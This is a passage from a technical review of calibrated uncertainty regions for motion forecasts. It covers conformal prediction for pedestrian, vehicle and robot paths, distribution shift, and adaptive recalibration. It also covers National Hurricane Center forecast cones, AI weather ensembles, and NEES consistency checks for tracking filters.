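| Linear, Gaussian noise | 3.4% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 6% |
| Linear, heavier-tailed noise | 13.8% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Nonlinear | 67.5% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Nonlinear, filter uses a wrong model | 100% | 2.5% | 4.8% | Under 1% |

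The union bound alone does not help if the spread is wrong. In the last system, the filter's 95 percent regions missed the true path at 91 percent of single moments, and even at the 99.95 percent level, every path was outside its region at some point. Conformal calibration fixed this with either method, and the union bound made the regions at most 10 percent wider.

That drawback could be greater for pedestrian forecasts. A Kalman filter receives a new measurement at every step, so its errors fade and a path of 100 steps contains many nearly unrelated chances to miss. Without new measurements, a forecast's errors accumulate, and misses at different steps are more likely to occur together.

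The researchers also compared regions for single moments with regions for whole paths of 50 steps. The pendulum in this test has two coordinates, its angle and its rate of turning, and the chaotic Lorenz system has three. The filter's own 95 percent regions missed the true state at 14 percent of single moments for the pendulum and 42 percent for the Lorenz system. The table gives region sizes relative to those original regions.

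| System and region | Single moments missed | Size | Whole paths missed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, resized ellipse | 4.6% | 1.4 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Pendulum, learned Gaussian mixture | 4.8% | 1.1 | 5.0% | 2.3 |
| Lorenz, resized ellipsoid | 4.2% | 7.3 | 3.8% | 21.0 |
| Lorenz, learned Gaussian mixture | 4.5% | 1.8 | 3.5% | 6.0 |

Covering whole paths instead of single moments made the regions two to three and a half times as large. For the Lorenz system, the choice of shape affected the regions' size as much. The learned mixture's regions for whole paths were smaller than the resized ellipsoid's regions for single moments.

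### Joint regions and coverage within groups

A score can also add up the errors along a path instead of taking the largest. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, divide the squared error at each step by its recent average and then average over all steps. The paths with a score below the threshold form an ellipsoid in a space with one dimension per step. They set the threshold from past cases that resemble the current one and compare the resulting ellipsoid with a box based on the union bound.

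They tested the two on hourly wind power and bicycle rentals, which pose the same problem as moving objects, that of covering several future steps at once. The regions were meant to contain the complete sequence 90 percent of the time. They sorted the test cases into four groups by conditions known in advance. Root volume is the side length of a cube with the same volume as the region, so it measures the size per step.

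| Data and steps | Region | Overall coverage | Coverage in the four groups | Root volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 3 | Ellipsoid | 90.0% | 87.7–91.0% | 127 |
| Wind, 3 | Union-bound box | 96.5% | 91.1–97.6% | 152 |
| Wind, 10 | Ellipsoid | 90.4% | 84.3–91.7% | 205 |
| Wind, 10 | Union-bound box | 97.8% | 96.3–98.2% | 235 |
| Bicycles, 3 | Ellipsoid | 90.2% | 89.4–92.4% | 2.35 |
| Bicycles, 3 | Union-bound box | 92.3% | 86.3–100% | 2.65 |
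| Bicycles, 10 | Ellipsoid | 89.5% | 88.4–97.0% | 3.93 |
| Bicycles, 10 | Union-bound box | 90.8% | 87.6–100% | 3.99 |

The ellipsoids were smaller than the box in every test, and their overall coverage was closer to 90 percent. For wind power over ten steps, however, their coverage fell to 84 percent in one group, while the box's stayed above 96 percent in all four. Someone who needs at least 90 percent coverage in every group would choose the box. The comparison does not show how much of the box's extra size comes from the union bound, because only the ellipsoids adapt to current conditions.

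In one of He and Yang's simulations, with three steps and noise that varied with the inputs, the box covered 90.2 percent of paths overall but only 82.4 percent in the noisiest of four groups. The ellipsoid covered between 89.6 and 89.8 percent in every group. Whole-path coverage therefore does not guarantee conditional coverage.

An ellipsoid's smaller volume can be misleading for planning, which requires a region to avoid at each step. The ellipsoid allows a large error at one step if the other errors are small. With twelve independent, correctly scaled Gaussian errors in the plane, the sum of squared distances stays below 36.4 in 95 percent of cases, so a single step could be off by up to √36.4 = 6.0 standard deviations. The maximum score limits every step to 3.3. A planner that draws a separate region for each step from the ellipsoid would have to avoid circles nearly twice as wide.

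### Between the sampled moments

A path can be inside its region at 0.4 and 0.8 seconds but outside it in between. Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling*, use a limit on speed to cover the times in between. They first use the maximum scaled error to cover the path at all sampled moments. Between two of these moments, the speed limit means that the object must be close enough to both regions to have travelled from one to the other.

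Suppose a pedestrian walks no faster than 2 metres per second and the region at each sampled moment is a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Halfway between samples 0.4 seconds apart, the pedestrian is at most 0.4 metres from their position at either sample. The region at that moment is therefore the overlap of two circles with radii of 1.4 metres, one around each forecast position.

If the speed limit is unknown, the researchers estimate it from densely sampled recordings. Even these can miss a brief peak in speed, so the researchers add a margin based on how much the highest measured speed drops when they keep only some of the samples. This works if dense sampling generally misses less than sparse sampling, which is plausible but cannot be verified directly because the true peaks are unobserved.

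The method allows a 5 percent chance of a miss at the sampled moments and another 5 percent chance that the estimated speed limit is wrong, so it guarantees 90 percent coverage. In a simulation of an object moving along a line, with nine fixed samples in ten seconds, average coverage was 95 percent. Every estimated limit was higher than the true one, so the second 5 percent wasn't needed. The simulation capped all speeds at the same value, which probably made the limit easier to estimate than it would be in traffic.

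### Several road users at once

A route is safe only if the car avoids everyone nearby, so the same problem arises across road users. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, used Trajectron++ to forecast how other vehicles accelerate and turn. They calibrated intervals for these controls and computed every position that a vehicle could reach with them. To limit the chance that any of N vehicles leaves its region to γ, they allow each one a miss probability of

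α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N)

With five vehicles and γ = 5 percent, the formula allows each vehicle a 1.02 percent chance of a miss. It assumes that, given the past, the vehicles act independently, which is doubtful when two drivers negotiate a merge. But the assumption makes little difference, because the union bound allows 1.00 percent each without it. Even in the worst case, using 1.02 percent would make the overall chance of a miss 5 × 1.02 = 5.1 percent.

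Muthali and colleagues adjust the intervals while the vehicle is driving, so that the miss rate approaches its target over time. This controls the long-run average miss rate but does not guarantee any individual forecast. The method requires a fixed number of vehicles, so they consider only the nearest ones, up to that number. They tried it in planning simulations with recorded driving data and in an experiment with Boeing vehicles.

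Applying the union bound to both steps and road users quickly increases the calibration data needed and the size of each region. Five pedestrians and twelve steps make 60 regions, each with a level of 99.92 percent. This level requires at least 1,199 calibration scenes and a Gaussian radius of 3.77 standard deviations, which is 54 percent larger than the radius of a single 95 percent region.

Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by using the largest error among all pedestrians in a scene as the score for each step. Forecasting twelve steps then requires 239 calibration scenes, regardless of how many people are present. But everyone gets the same radius, including people who are easy to predict. The radius also depends on the size of the crowd, since the largest of ten errors is usually larger than the largest of three. Lindemann and colleagues leave scenes with an arbitrary number of people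 to future work.

### Are the guaranteed regions too large to plan with?

The CARLA experiment supports this objection. When the planner had to commit to a route for the full 30 seconds, no route avoided all the regions. Lindemann and colleagues also mention the robot freezing problem, in which a robot stops because the uncertain areas around people block every way forward.

Their remedy is to replan at every step. The planner looks several steps ahead but carries out only the first step before making a new forecast. Safety then depends only on the regions one step ahead, which are the smallest. In the example with the constant velocity error, the union-bound radius is 0.33 metres at step 1 and 3.97 metres at step 12. In the ORCA experiment, replanning reduced the average value of the planner's objective, which is based on the robot's squared speed, from 414 to 367 (11 percent). In CARLA,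 it allowed the car to cross an intersection for which no fixed plan existed.

Replanning still requires data, because the union bound must count every planning step of the trip. A one-hour drive with two steps per second has 7,200 steps, so a 95 percent guarantee for the whole drive would require at least 143,999 calibration paths. The Gaussian radius would only double, to 4.87 standard deviations, but real errors with heavier tails could require a much larger radius. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a permitted route at every step, so it does not apply to a robot that is already boxed in.

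Changing a region's shape can reduce its area more than weakening its guarantee. Lützow and colleagues forecast a vehicle's position at an intersection 3 seconds ahead, where the errors formed three separate clusters. A single ellipse had an average area of 5.64 in their units, while three smaller ellipses, one for each cluster, had a total area of 2.76. Both exceeded the target of 95 percent coverage in all 500 repetitions. This test concerned single moments, but halving the area would more than offset the 83 percent increase in area that the union bound causes for twelve Gaussian steps.

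Large regions can help keep the guarantee valid. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not change how pedestrians walk, and expect this to hold approximately if a car drives cautiously. A planner with smaller regions would pass closer to people, who might then step aside or stop in ways that do not appear in the calibration paths.

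## When conditions change: turning cars, new scenes and sparse data

The conformal guarantee holds only for the mix of situations in the calibration data. In the earlier example with 900 pedestrians walking straight and 100 turning, coverage was 95 percent overall, but 98 percent for those walking straight and 68 percent for those turning. At a corner where 40 percent of people turn, the same regions would have only 86 percent coverage.

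Statisticians call this kind of change between calibration and use "distribution shift". Here only the mix of situations changes, but errors can also grow within a situation, for instance when a road freezes. Using separate regions for each situation can correct for a changed mix, but not for larger errors within a situation.

### Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* measures a shift of this kind on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A very simple forecaster observes a vehicle for two seconds and assumes that it will keep its speed and heading for the next six. The nominal 90 percent region is a circle around the position predicted for the end of those six seconds. Split conformal prediction sets the circle's radius from 1,000 calibration cases,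 and the researchers repeated each calibration 1,000 times with different cases.

When the calibration and test cases came from the same mix of 49,787 trajectories, the circles had an average radius of 24.0 metres and average coverage of 90.1 percent. The researchers then calibrated on vehicles that drove straight and tested on vehicles that turned. The 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 metres for straight driving and 29.7 metres for turning. The new circles, with an average radius of 20.3 metres, were therefore too small and contained only 66.9 percent of the turning vehicles. None of the 1,000 calibrations reached 90 percent coverage.

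Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, because this forecaster's errors depend on how vehicles move and hardly at all on the city. A trained network can be more sensitive to location. In the leave-one-out pedestrian tests, DSTIGCN's average coverage gap nearly tripled at unfamiliar locations.

The researchers also tried enlarging the circles to allow for shift. One method adds a fixed distance to the radius and assumes that no percentile of the error will grow by more than that distance. Other methods add a distance and also raise the nominal level by 5 percentage points, to allow for 5 percent of the errors growing by any amount.

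| Allowance for shift | Average radius | Average coverage of turning vehicles | Calibrations that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| 8 m, plus a margin for chance | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| 5 m and 5 points | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| 5 m and 5 points, plus a margin for chance | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |

These allowances restored coverage, but someone has to choose them in advance. The 90th percentile grew by 9.5 metres, more than the 8-metre allowance assumed. The circles were still large enough because the margin for chance differences between calibration sets added nearly 3 metres. In the same paper's image classification test, a fixed allowance was enough for slightly corrupted photographs but not for badly corrupted ones.

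Calibrating on turning vehicles would give a radius of about 29.7 metres, which is smaller than any of the allowances would give, and the circles for straight driving could stay at 20 metres. Even these circles are too large for most planning. A better forecaster would shrink them, but it would still need larger regions for turns if its errors were larger on turns.

### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

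The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a manufacturer draws one set, computes one radius and installs it in every car. If that set happens to contain few large errors, the radius is too small in every car.

Only 55 percent of the calibrations on the unshifted nuScenes data reached 90 percent coverage. Using the 913th smallest of the 1,000 errors as the threshold, instead of the usual 901st, raises the chance of reaching that coverage to 90 percent. In the experiment, a correction of this size increased the average radius only from 24.0 to 24.8 metres, and 89 percent of the calibrations reached 90 percent coverage.

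The stricter guarantee also requires more data. Suppose the threshold is the largest of K calibration errors. Coverage is below 95 percent only if all K errors lie below the true 95th percentile, which happens with probability 0.95ᴷ. This probability first falls below 5 percent at K = 59. A 95 percent region therefore needs at least 59 cases for 95 percent confidence in its coverage, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. A 99 percent region needs 299 cases for the same confidence.

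Extra confidence of this kind protects against an unlucky calibration set but not against a shift in conditions. For example, even a thousand well-chosen cases of straight driving contain no information about turns.

### A separate threshold for each situation

If the kind of situation is visible in advance, each kind can have its own threshold. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that forecasts its own position and velocity one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The Gaussian forecast is correct on normal ground but does not account for slippery ground, which amplifies the robot's movements by a factor of 1.3. The table shows the range of coverage over four maps at a nominal level of 90 percent.

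| Regions | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gaussian | 90% | 6% |
| One threshold for all cases | 100% | 62–72% |
| Separate thresholds by group | 91% | 91–94% |

The single threshold was a poor compromise because it made the regions too small on slippery ground and too large on normal ground. On normal ground, the typical region had 40 to 53 times the volume of the smallest adequate one. The region spans two position and two velocity coordinates, so it was about 2.5 to 2.7 times as wide as necessary in each.

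Marques and Berenson form the groups with a decision tree that sorts cases by the robot's velocity, its chosen acceleration and a compressed camera view of the ground ahead. They set the thresholds for each map using only the other three maps. The method can therefore work in a new place that looks similar to the old ones, if ice is just as slippery there.

The method needed between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded movements. It used 70 percent of them to form the groups and the rest to set the thresholds, because the guarantee requires separate data for the two steps. Each group had to contain at least 300 of the movements used for grouping, which leaves roughly 130 for setting the threshold in the smallest groups. With 130 movements, the true coverage of a 90 percent region varies by about 2.6 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

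A simulator can easily produce such data, but rare situations in real traffic are harder to collect. The stricter guarantee requires 59 cases for a 95 percent region. If a situation makes up 10 percent of traffic, researchers need about 590 recordings to get that many. For a situation that makes up 0.1 percent, such as a cyclist swerving in heavy rain, they need about 59,000.

The groups must be based on visible signs, such as a turning lane or falling speed, so each group still includes both cars that turn and cars that do not, and its coverage is an average over the two.

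In *Kairos*, Catalano, Placed and colleagues (2026) measured coverage where data are sparse. Their system lets a patrolling robot learn how people move through each 40-centimetre cell of a building. It forecasts people's speed and the share heading in each of eight directions, but not anyone's position. The nominal 95 percent intervals for speed had 95 percent coverage in a shopping mall and a railway station. The intervals for direction shares did worse in cells of the mall that few people had crossed during training.

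| Training crossings of the cell | Time windows tested | Coverage of 95% intervals for direction shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above 200 | 8.6 million | 93.6% |
| Below 200 | 12,384 | 86.6% |
| Below 50 (included in the row above) | 2,440 | 83.2% |

Only about one window in 700 came from cells with little data, so these cells had little effect on overall coverage, which was 93.5 percent. The intervals widened in these cells, but not enough. Catalano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to using Gaussian intervals for shares, which can only lie between 0 and 1.

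Their forecasts of direction also adapt slowly because every past observation has equal weight. Suppose 80 percent of the first 1,000 people in a corridor walk east, and the share then drops to 20 percent. After 200 more people, the estimate is still 70 percent, ignoring daily rhythms.

### Calibrating on altered demonstrations

Researchers can also alter their data to resemble conditions they expect but have not recorded. *ELLIPSE* does this for a four-legged, stair-climbing robot that predicts its own route as five waypoints, half a metre apart. The human demonstrations follow good paths, so they rarely show the robot off course. The researchers therefore computed what the laser scanner would have measured if the robot had been up to 20 centimetres to the side or turned by up to 30 degrees, and paired each computed scan with the route back.

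The regions were calibrated on two staircases and tested on two others, using recordings of a robot following its own forecasts. They were meant to contain the true path 90 percent of the time.

| Training data | Calibration data | Coverage, nearest waypoint | Coverage, farthest waypoint | Average coverage | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 49% | 73% | 59% | 0.31 m² |
| Clean | Altered | 73% | 91% | 82% | 0.71 m² |
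| Altered | Altered | 84% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 m² |

Calibrating on altered demonstrations more than doubled the region's area, because the network trained on clean ones made large errors once the robot was off course. Calibration fits the region to these errors but cannot reduce them, as better training data can. Training on altered demonstrations as well reduced the area by a third and raised coverage to the nominal level.

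Coverage was lowest at the nearest waypoint in all three versions, another exception to the idea that overconfidence grows with the horizon. The test set had only two staircases, so the results are weak evidence of how much coverage varies between buildings.

### Widening after a miss and narrowing after a hit

The methods so far require someone to anticipate the change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the regions while the forecaster is in use. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, give its update rule as

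αₜ₊₁ = αₜ − γ(errₜ − α)

where α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the miss rate used to size the region at time t. The value of errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the adjustment.

With a target miss rate of 5 percent, γ = 0.01 and a current αₜ of 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ to 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0405, so the next region has a nominal level of 95.95 percent. A hit raises αₜ to 0.0505, and the level falls to 94.95 percent. For a Gaussian forecast, the radius changes from 2.45 standard deviations to 2.53 after a miss or 2.44 after a hit. Undoing the adjustment from one miss takes 19 hits, which is the ratio of hits to misses at 95 percent coverage.

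Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives the observed miss rate:

α + (first αₜ − last αₜ) ÷ γT

The last αₜ cannot drift far. If it reaches zero, the region becomes the entire plane, so the next forecast must be a hit. If it reaches 1, the region is empty, so the next forecast must be a miss. In the example, the miss rate is at most 5.6 percent over 1,000 forecasts, whatever the traffic does, but it could be as high as 11 percent over 100.

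A larger γ tightens this limit but makes the regions erratic. With γ = 0.1, one miss would move αₜ from 0.05 to −0.045, and the next ten regions would each cover the entire plane.

The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to the next forecast. If 5 percent of forecasts are for turning cars, a system can achieve exactly 95 percent coverage even if its regions miss the true path of every turning car, as long as they contain the path of every car driving straight. Applying the rule separately to each group that can be identified at forecast time would reduce this problem, but the regions for rare groups would adapt slowly because they would receive few updates.

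Feedback also arrives late, because a forecast 12 steps ahead can be checked only after those 12 steps, or 4.8 seconds in the pedestrian data. By then the system has issued eleven more forecasts for the same horizon, and a pedestrian it misjudged may already have crossed the road.

Li and colleagues keep a separate αₜ for each horizon and update it when that horizon's outcome arrives. They then choose the values for all horizons together, based on how past errors at different horizons were related. Each chosen value can differ from its αₜ by at most a set fraction. If that fraction is 50 percent, an αₜ of 0.05 can become anything from 0.025 to 0.075. They prove that the long-run average still holds at every horizon.

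Huang, He and Miao, in *CUQDS* (2025), tested a related rule on car forecasts from Argoverse. After each forecast, the rule raises the conformal threshold if the average miss rate so far is above the target and lowers it if the rate is below. At a nominal level of 90 percent, the rule increased coverage for four networks from 50–60 percent to 72–83 percent. For LaneGCN, the adjusted threshold gave 74.6 percent coverage, compared with 40.2 percent for a fixed threshold from split conformal prediction.

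The adjustments helped, but average coverage was still 7 to 18 percentage points too low after 39,472 forecasts. A long-run guarantee can therefore be of little use over a real test if the adjustments are too small.

The shift that the experiment measured is also unclear, since the calibration and test cases came from the official training and validation parts of one dataset. If the two parts were alike, the fixed threshold should have reached about 90 percent coverage. Coverage of 40 percent means that the parts differed greatly or that the calibration did not match how Huang and colleagues counted hits.

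They supplied the true path after every forecast. A car can often observe that path by keeping watch on the other road users, but some disappear from view. If people who turn a corner disappear more often than people who walk straight, the system will record too few misses and make its regions too small.

*ELLIPSE* notes that when a robot predicts its own waypoints, a person would usually have to mark the correct ones during the run. When the researchers supplied them, an online method raised average coverage from 59 to 86 percent for the network trained and calibrated on clean demonstrations. The resulting regions averaged 0.76 square metres, larger than those of the network trained on altered demonstrations.

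### When people react to the robot

A robot can cause a distribution shift by moving. Suppose the earlier pedestrian forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 metre along the path and 0.4 metres across it, is correct for undisturbed pedestrians. If a robot passes close by and the pedestrian steps half a metre sideways, the true position shifts by 1.25 standard deviations, and coverage of the 95 percent region falls to 82 percent.

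Recalibrating on these encounters would make the ellipse 29 percent longer along each axis. If the planner then kept further away and people no longer stepped aside, coverage would rise to 99 percent. Recalibrating on the new encounters would shrink the ellipse to its original size, and the robot would again pass too closely. Each calibration is correct for the data it uses, but it changes the planner's behaviour, which makes that data out of date.

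Adaptive conformal inference would keep its long-run average coverage even here, because its proof holds for any sequence of hits and misses. But coverage could average 95 percent while being 82 percent a quarter of the time and 99 percent the rest, and it would be low when the robot was closest to people.

Several planning experiments cannot measure this effect. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed their simulated robot among recorded pedestrians, and Catalano and colleagues replayed recordings to test whether a robot could find people. The recorded people follow the same paths whatever the robot does. Lindemann and colleagues did measure coverage during simulated driving, but to guarantee it they assumed that the car does not affect how pedestrians walk.

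In the stair-climbing experiment, a robot's own mistakes changed the views from which it made its next forecasts. For the network trained and calibrated on clean demonstrations, average coverage was 67 percent when a person deliberately steered the robot in zigzags and sharp turns, and 59 percent on the recordings in which the robot followed learned forecasts. This is only a partial comparison, because it involves the robot's effect on its own inputs and does not show how much coverage falls when people step aside, stop or speed up.

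Measuring that would require running the planner among people who are free to react, saving each region before the robot moves and then checking where the people went. Researchers would have to repeat the test after every recalibration to see whether the regions and the planner's behavior stabilize. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* lists extending coverage guarantees to planning and control, where forecasts influence what happens next, as an open problem.

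## Forecasts hours and days ahead: hurricane tracks and spacecraft orbits

Hurricane and spacecraft forecasts extend days ahead, and their regions can be hundreds of kilometres wide. The US National Hurricane Center sizes its regions from the errors of its past forecasts, so they are about right on average but the same size for every storm. Spacecraft engineers start from the uncertainty in a satellite's present position and velocity and use the equations of motion to calculate how that uncertainty changes over time. This gives each satellite its own region, but the region is the right size only if the engineers have described the sources of error correctly.

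### The hurricane forecast cone

The cone on hurricane maps shows the probable track of a storm's centre over the next five days. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw it by placing circles along the forecast track, at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and enclosing the area that the circles sweep out. Each circle is large enough to hold two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years.

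The nominal level is therefore 67 percent. If the errors were Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, a 95 percent circle would have a radius 65 percent larger. For an Atlantic storm five days ahead, that would be about 330 nautical miles instead of 200. The table gives the radii and average errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Hours ahead | 2026 radius, Pacific | 2026 radius, Atlantic | 2025 radius, Atlantic | Mean Atlantic error, 2020–2024 | Mean Atlantic error, 2025 |
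|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| 24 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 34 | 33 |
| 36 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| 48 | 56 | 62 | 67 | 59 | 53 |
| 60 | 66 | 77 | 82 | 74 | 68 |
| 72 | 78 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| 96 | 106 | 134 | 142 | 129 | 111 |
| 120 | 138 | 200 | 213 | 185 | 162 |

Each circle's radius is based on past errors at the same lead time, so the circles grow as fast as those errors did. This avoids the drop in coverage at longer lead times seen in Trajectron++'s pedestrian forecasts.

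The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* reports that most circles shrank by 3 to 8 percent compared with 2025, because recent forecasts were more accurate. The two-thirds rule, in use since 2007, did not change. From 2002 until 2007, each circle's radius was the average forecast error over the previous ten years.

### How often storms stay inside the cone

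The circles are sized to contain two-thirds of past forecast errors, so testing them requires forecasts from the following season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) evaluate the Center's 2025 forecasts in *Forecast Verification Report*, but their tables list average errors, not the share of storms inside the circles.

The averages allow a rough estimate. If errors are round Gaussian and a season's average error is m times the average of the years that set the circles, then

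coverage = 1 − (1/3)^(1/m²)

In the Atlantic, m was between 0.86 and 0.95 in 2025, depending on the lead time, which gives an estimated coverage of 70 to 77 percent. In the eastern North Pacific, where the Center set accuracy records, m was between 0.68 and 0.83, which gives an estimated coverage of 80 to 90 percent. The cone was therefore probably underconfident in both oceans. This tends to happen when forecasts improve, because the circles are still based on older, larger errors.

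Real errors have a heavier tail than a Gaussian. Cangialosi and colleagues note that a few very large errors, such as those for Philippe in 2023, raise the average above the median. The Atlantic sample is also small, with only 64 five-day forecasts for 2025, and many of these are for the same storm because the Center issues a new forecast every six hours.

The National Hurricane Center (2024) stated that a storm's entire five-day track stays within the cone "roughly 60-70% of the time". It used the same sentence in 2008, when the figure referred to a different five-year period, so either whole-track coverage hardly changed in 16 years or the Center kept an old estimate. The 2026 definition gives no whole-track figure.

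If the eight circles were independent and each contained the storm 67 percent of the time, they would contain the whole track only 4 percent of the time. The stated figure of 60 to 70 percent is much higher, partly because misses persist from one lead time to the next and partly because most timing errors do not put a storm outside the cone. A storm that follows the forecast line half a day late can be outside every circle at the relevant hour and still never leave the cone. The stated figure therefore mainly describes errors in direction and does not measure how reliable the forecast arrival time is for a coastal town.

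### One circle size for every storm

Suppose three-quarters of forecasts are for steady storms, whose position errors three days ahead have a standard deviation of 55 nautical miles in each direction. The other quarter are for erratic storms, with a standard deviation of 100. The Atlantic circle, with a radius of 95 nautical miles, contains 78 percent of the steady storms and 36 percent of the erratic ones. Overall coverage is 67 percent, as intended, but for people in the path of an erratic storm, the circle misses almost two times in three. To cover 67 percent of each type, separate circles would need radii of 82 and 148 nautical miles.

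Forecasters can partly tell in advance which storms will have smaller errors. Cangialosi and colleagues found that errors were smaller for storms that were already intense when the Center issued the forecast. Errors were also smaller when US coastal warnings were in effect, probably because aircraft were then collecting more observations. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) adds that storms carried by the trade winds are usually easier to forecast than those in the westerly winds further north. The Center could in principle size its circles separately for such groups, but it would then have fewer past errors from which to calculate each size.

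Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that nearly half of more than 2,800 Floridians surveyed mistakenly thought the cone showed every possible track. The cone also covers only the storm's centre, not the full area at risk. In 2022, Hurricane Ian moved towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official forecast had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Its storm surge flooded places well outside the cone.

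### The experimental 90 percent cone

During the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center issued an experimental cone alongside the usual one. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes the new cone's ellipses, whose axes come from the 90th percentiles of along-track error (how far the storm is ahead of or behind the forecast) and cross-track error (how far it is to the left or right). Henson reports that along-track errors dominate after four or five days, so the new cone is mainly longer and only a little wider. The Center collected public comments on it until the end of November.

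The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90 percent of the time. This would be too high if each half-axis were simply the 90th percentile of its own error. For Gaussian errors, that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the ellipse contains

1 − e^(−1.645²/2) = 74 percent

The rectangle around the ellipse contains 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). To contain 90 percent, an ellipse needs half-axes of 2.15 standard deviations, which is the 97th percentile of each error and 30 percent longer than the 90th. The Center says only that the axes are "based on" the 90th percentiles, so it may have lengthened them. Counting how many past positions fall inside the ellipses would show whether they contain 90 percent.

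### Regions from AI ensembles

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or use different versions of a model. Its members spread apart when a storm is hard to predict, so forecast regions based on an ensemble can vary from storm to storm. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) defines spread as the standard deviation of the members around their mean, and notes that in a perfect ensemble the spread equals the error of that mean. A spread-to-error ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. If the ensemble had no other fault, a ratio of 0.9 would mean that 95 percent regions contained 91 percent of the true positions.

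In *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts*, Zeba, Collins and colleagues (2026) used an AI weather model to produce 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023. The tracks of the 34 cyclones they followed were noticeably more uncertain than earlier estimates had suggested. A wider spread can correct overconfidence or make the forecasts underconfident, depending on how large the errors are.

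Other ensembles may spread too little at long lead times. *MAUSAM* (2025) compares GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF for cyclones near India. GenCast's spread stayed almost the same at longer lead times, while ECMWF's grew rapidly. Track errors normally grow with lead time, so a constant spread would eventually make the forecasts overconfident. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (2025) reports that the AI model FuXi-ENS had smaller errors and a considerably smaller spread than ECMWF's ensemble. These results do not show whether FuXi-ENS or ECMWF's ensemble is better calibrated.

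Physics-based ensembles can also be miscalibrated. Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026), in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, studied three of them on 138 intense cyclones. They note that the relationship between spread and error varies with the ocean basin, lead time and weather pattern. They also warn that a small spread does not guarantee a small error, because members that share a model can all be wrong in the same direction.

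The strongest evidence for AI ensembles concerns accuracy. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble was off by an average of 67 nautical miles three days ahead, compared with 81 for the official forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) scored ensembles by the probability density they gave to the observed positions. FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. Its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) was lower by 0.93, which corresponds to a density about 2.5 times as high. But NLL also rewards accuracy, so these results do not show how often a 95 percent region would contain the storm.

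### The consistency test for tracking filters

A small error in a satellite's estimated speed causes a large error in its forecast position after a few days. If the satellite is moving forward 1 centimetre per second faster than its operators think, it climbs into a slightly higher and slower orbit. It then falls behind its forecast position by an average of about 3 centimetres every second, or 10 kilometres in four days.

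Engineers use a tracking filter, such as a Kalman filter, to estimate a satellite's position and velocity, along with a covariance matrix for that estimate. They carry the covariance forward with the same kind of rule that Trajectron++ uses, adding uncertainty for forces the equations leave out, such as small variations in air drag. If they add too little, the 95 percent region will be too small.

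Engineers check the covariance by computing the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which is another name for the squared Mahalanobis distance d². For a correct filter, the average NEES equals the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a position on a map and 3 for a position in space. Many authors divide the NEES by this number so that the target is always 1.

A finite number of runs will rarely give exactly 2 or 3. Suppose engineers simulate 50 independent runs in two dimensions and compute d² once per run.

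1. If the filter is correct, the sum of the 50 values follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 × 2 = 100 degrees of freedom.
2. This sum lies between 74.2 and 129.6 in 95 percent of such tests.
3. Dividing by 50 gives limits of 1.48 and 2.59 for the average.

An average of 3.1 would therefore show that something is wrong. If the only fault were the predicted spread, the predicted standard deviations would be √(2 ÷ 3.1) = 0.80 times the true ones, and the 95 percent regions would contain about 85 percent of the true positions. An average of 1.2 would suggest that the predicted standard deviations are 29 percent too large.

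An average inside the limits is weaker evidence. A filter whose standard deviations are 12 percent too small has an expected average of about 2.59. It would pass roughly half the time, even though its 95 percent regions contain the true state only 90 percent of the time. With 500 runs, the limits narrow to 1.83 and 2.18. These limits apply only to independent runs, not to successive moments of one run.

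### Spacecraft forecasts up to four days ahead

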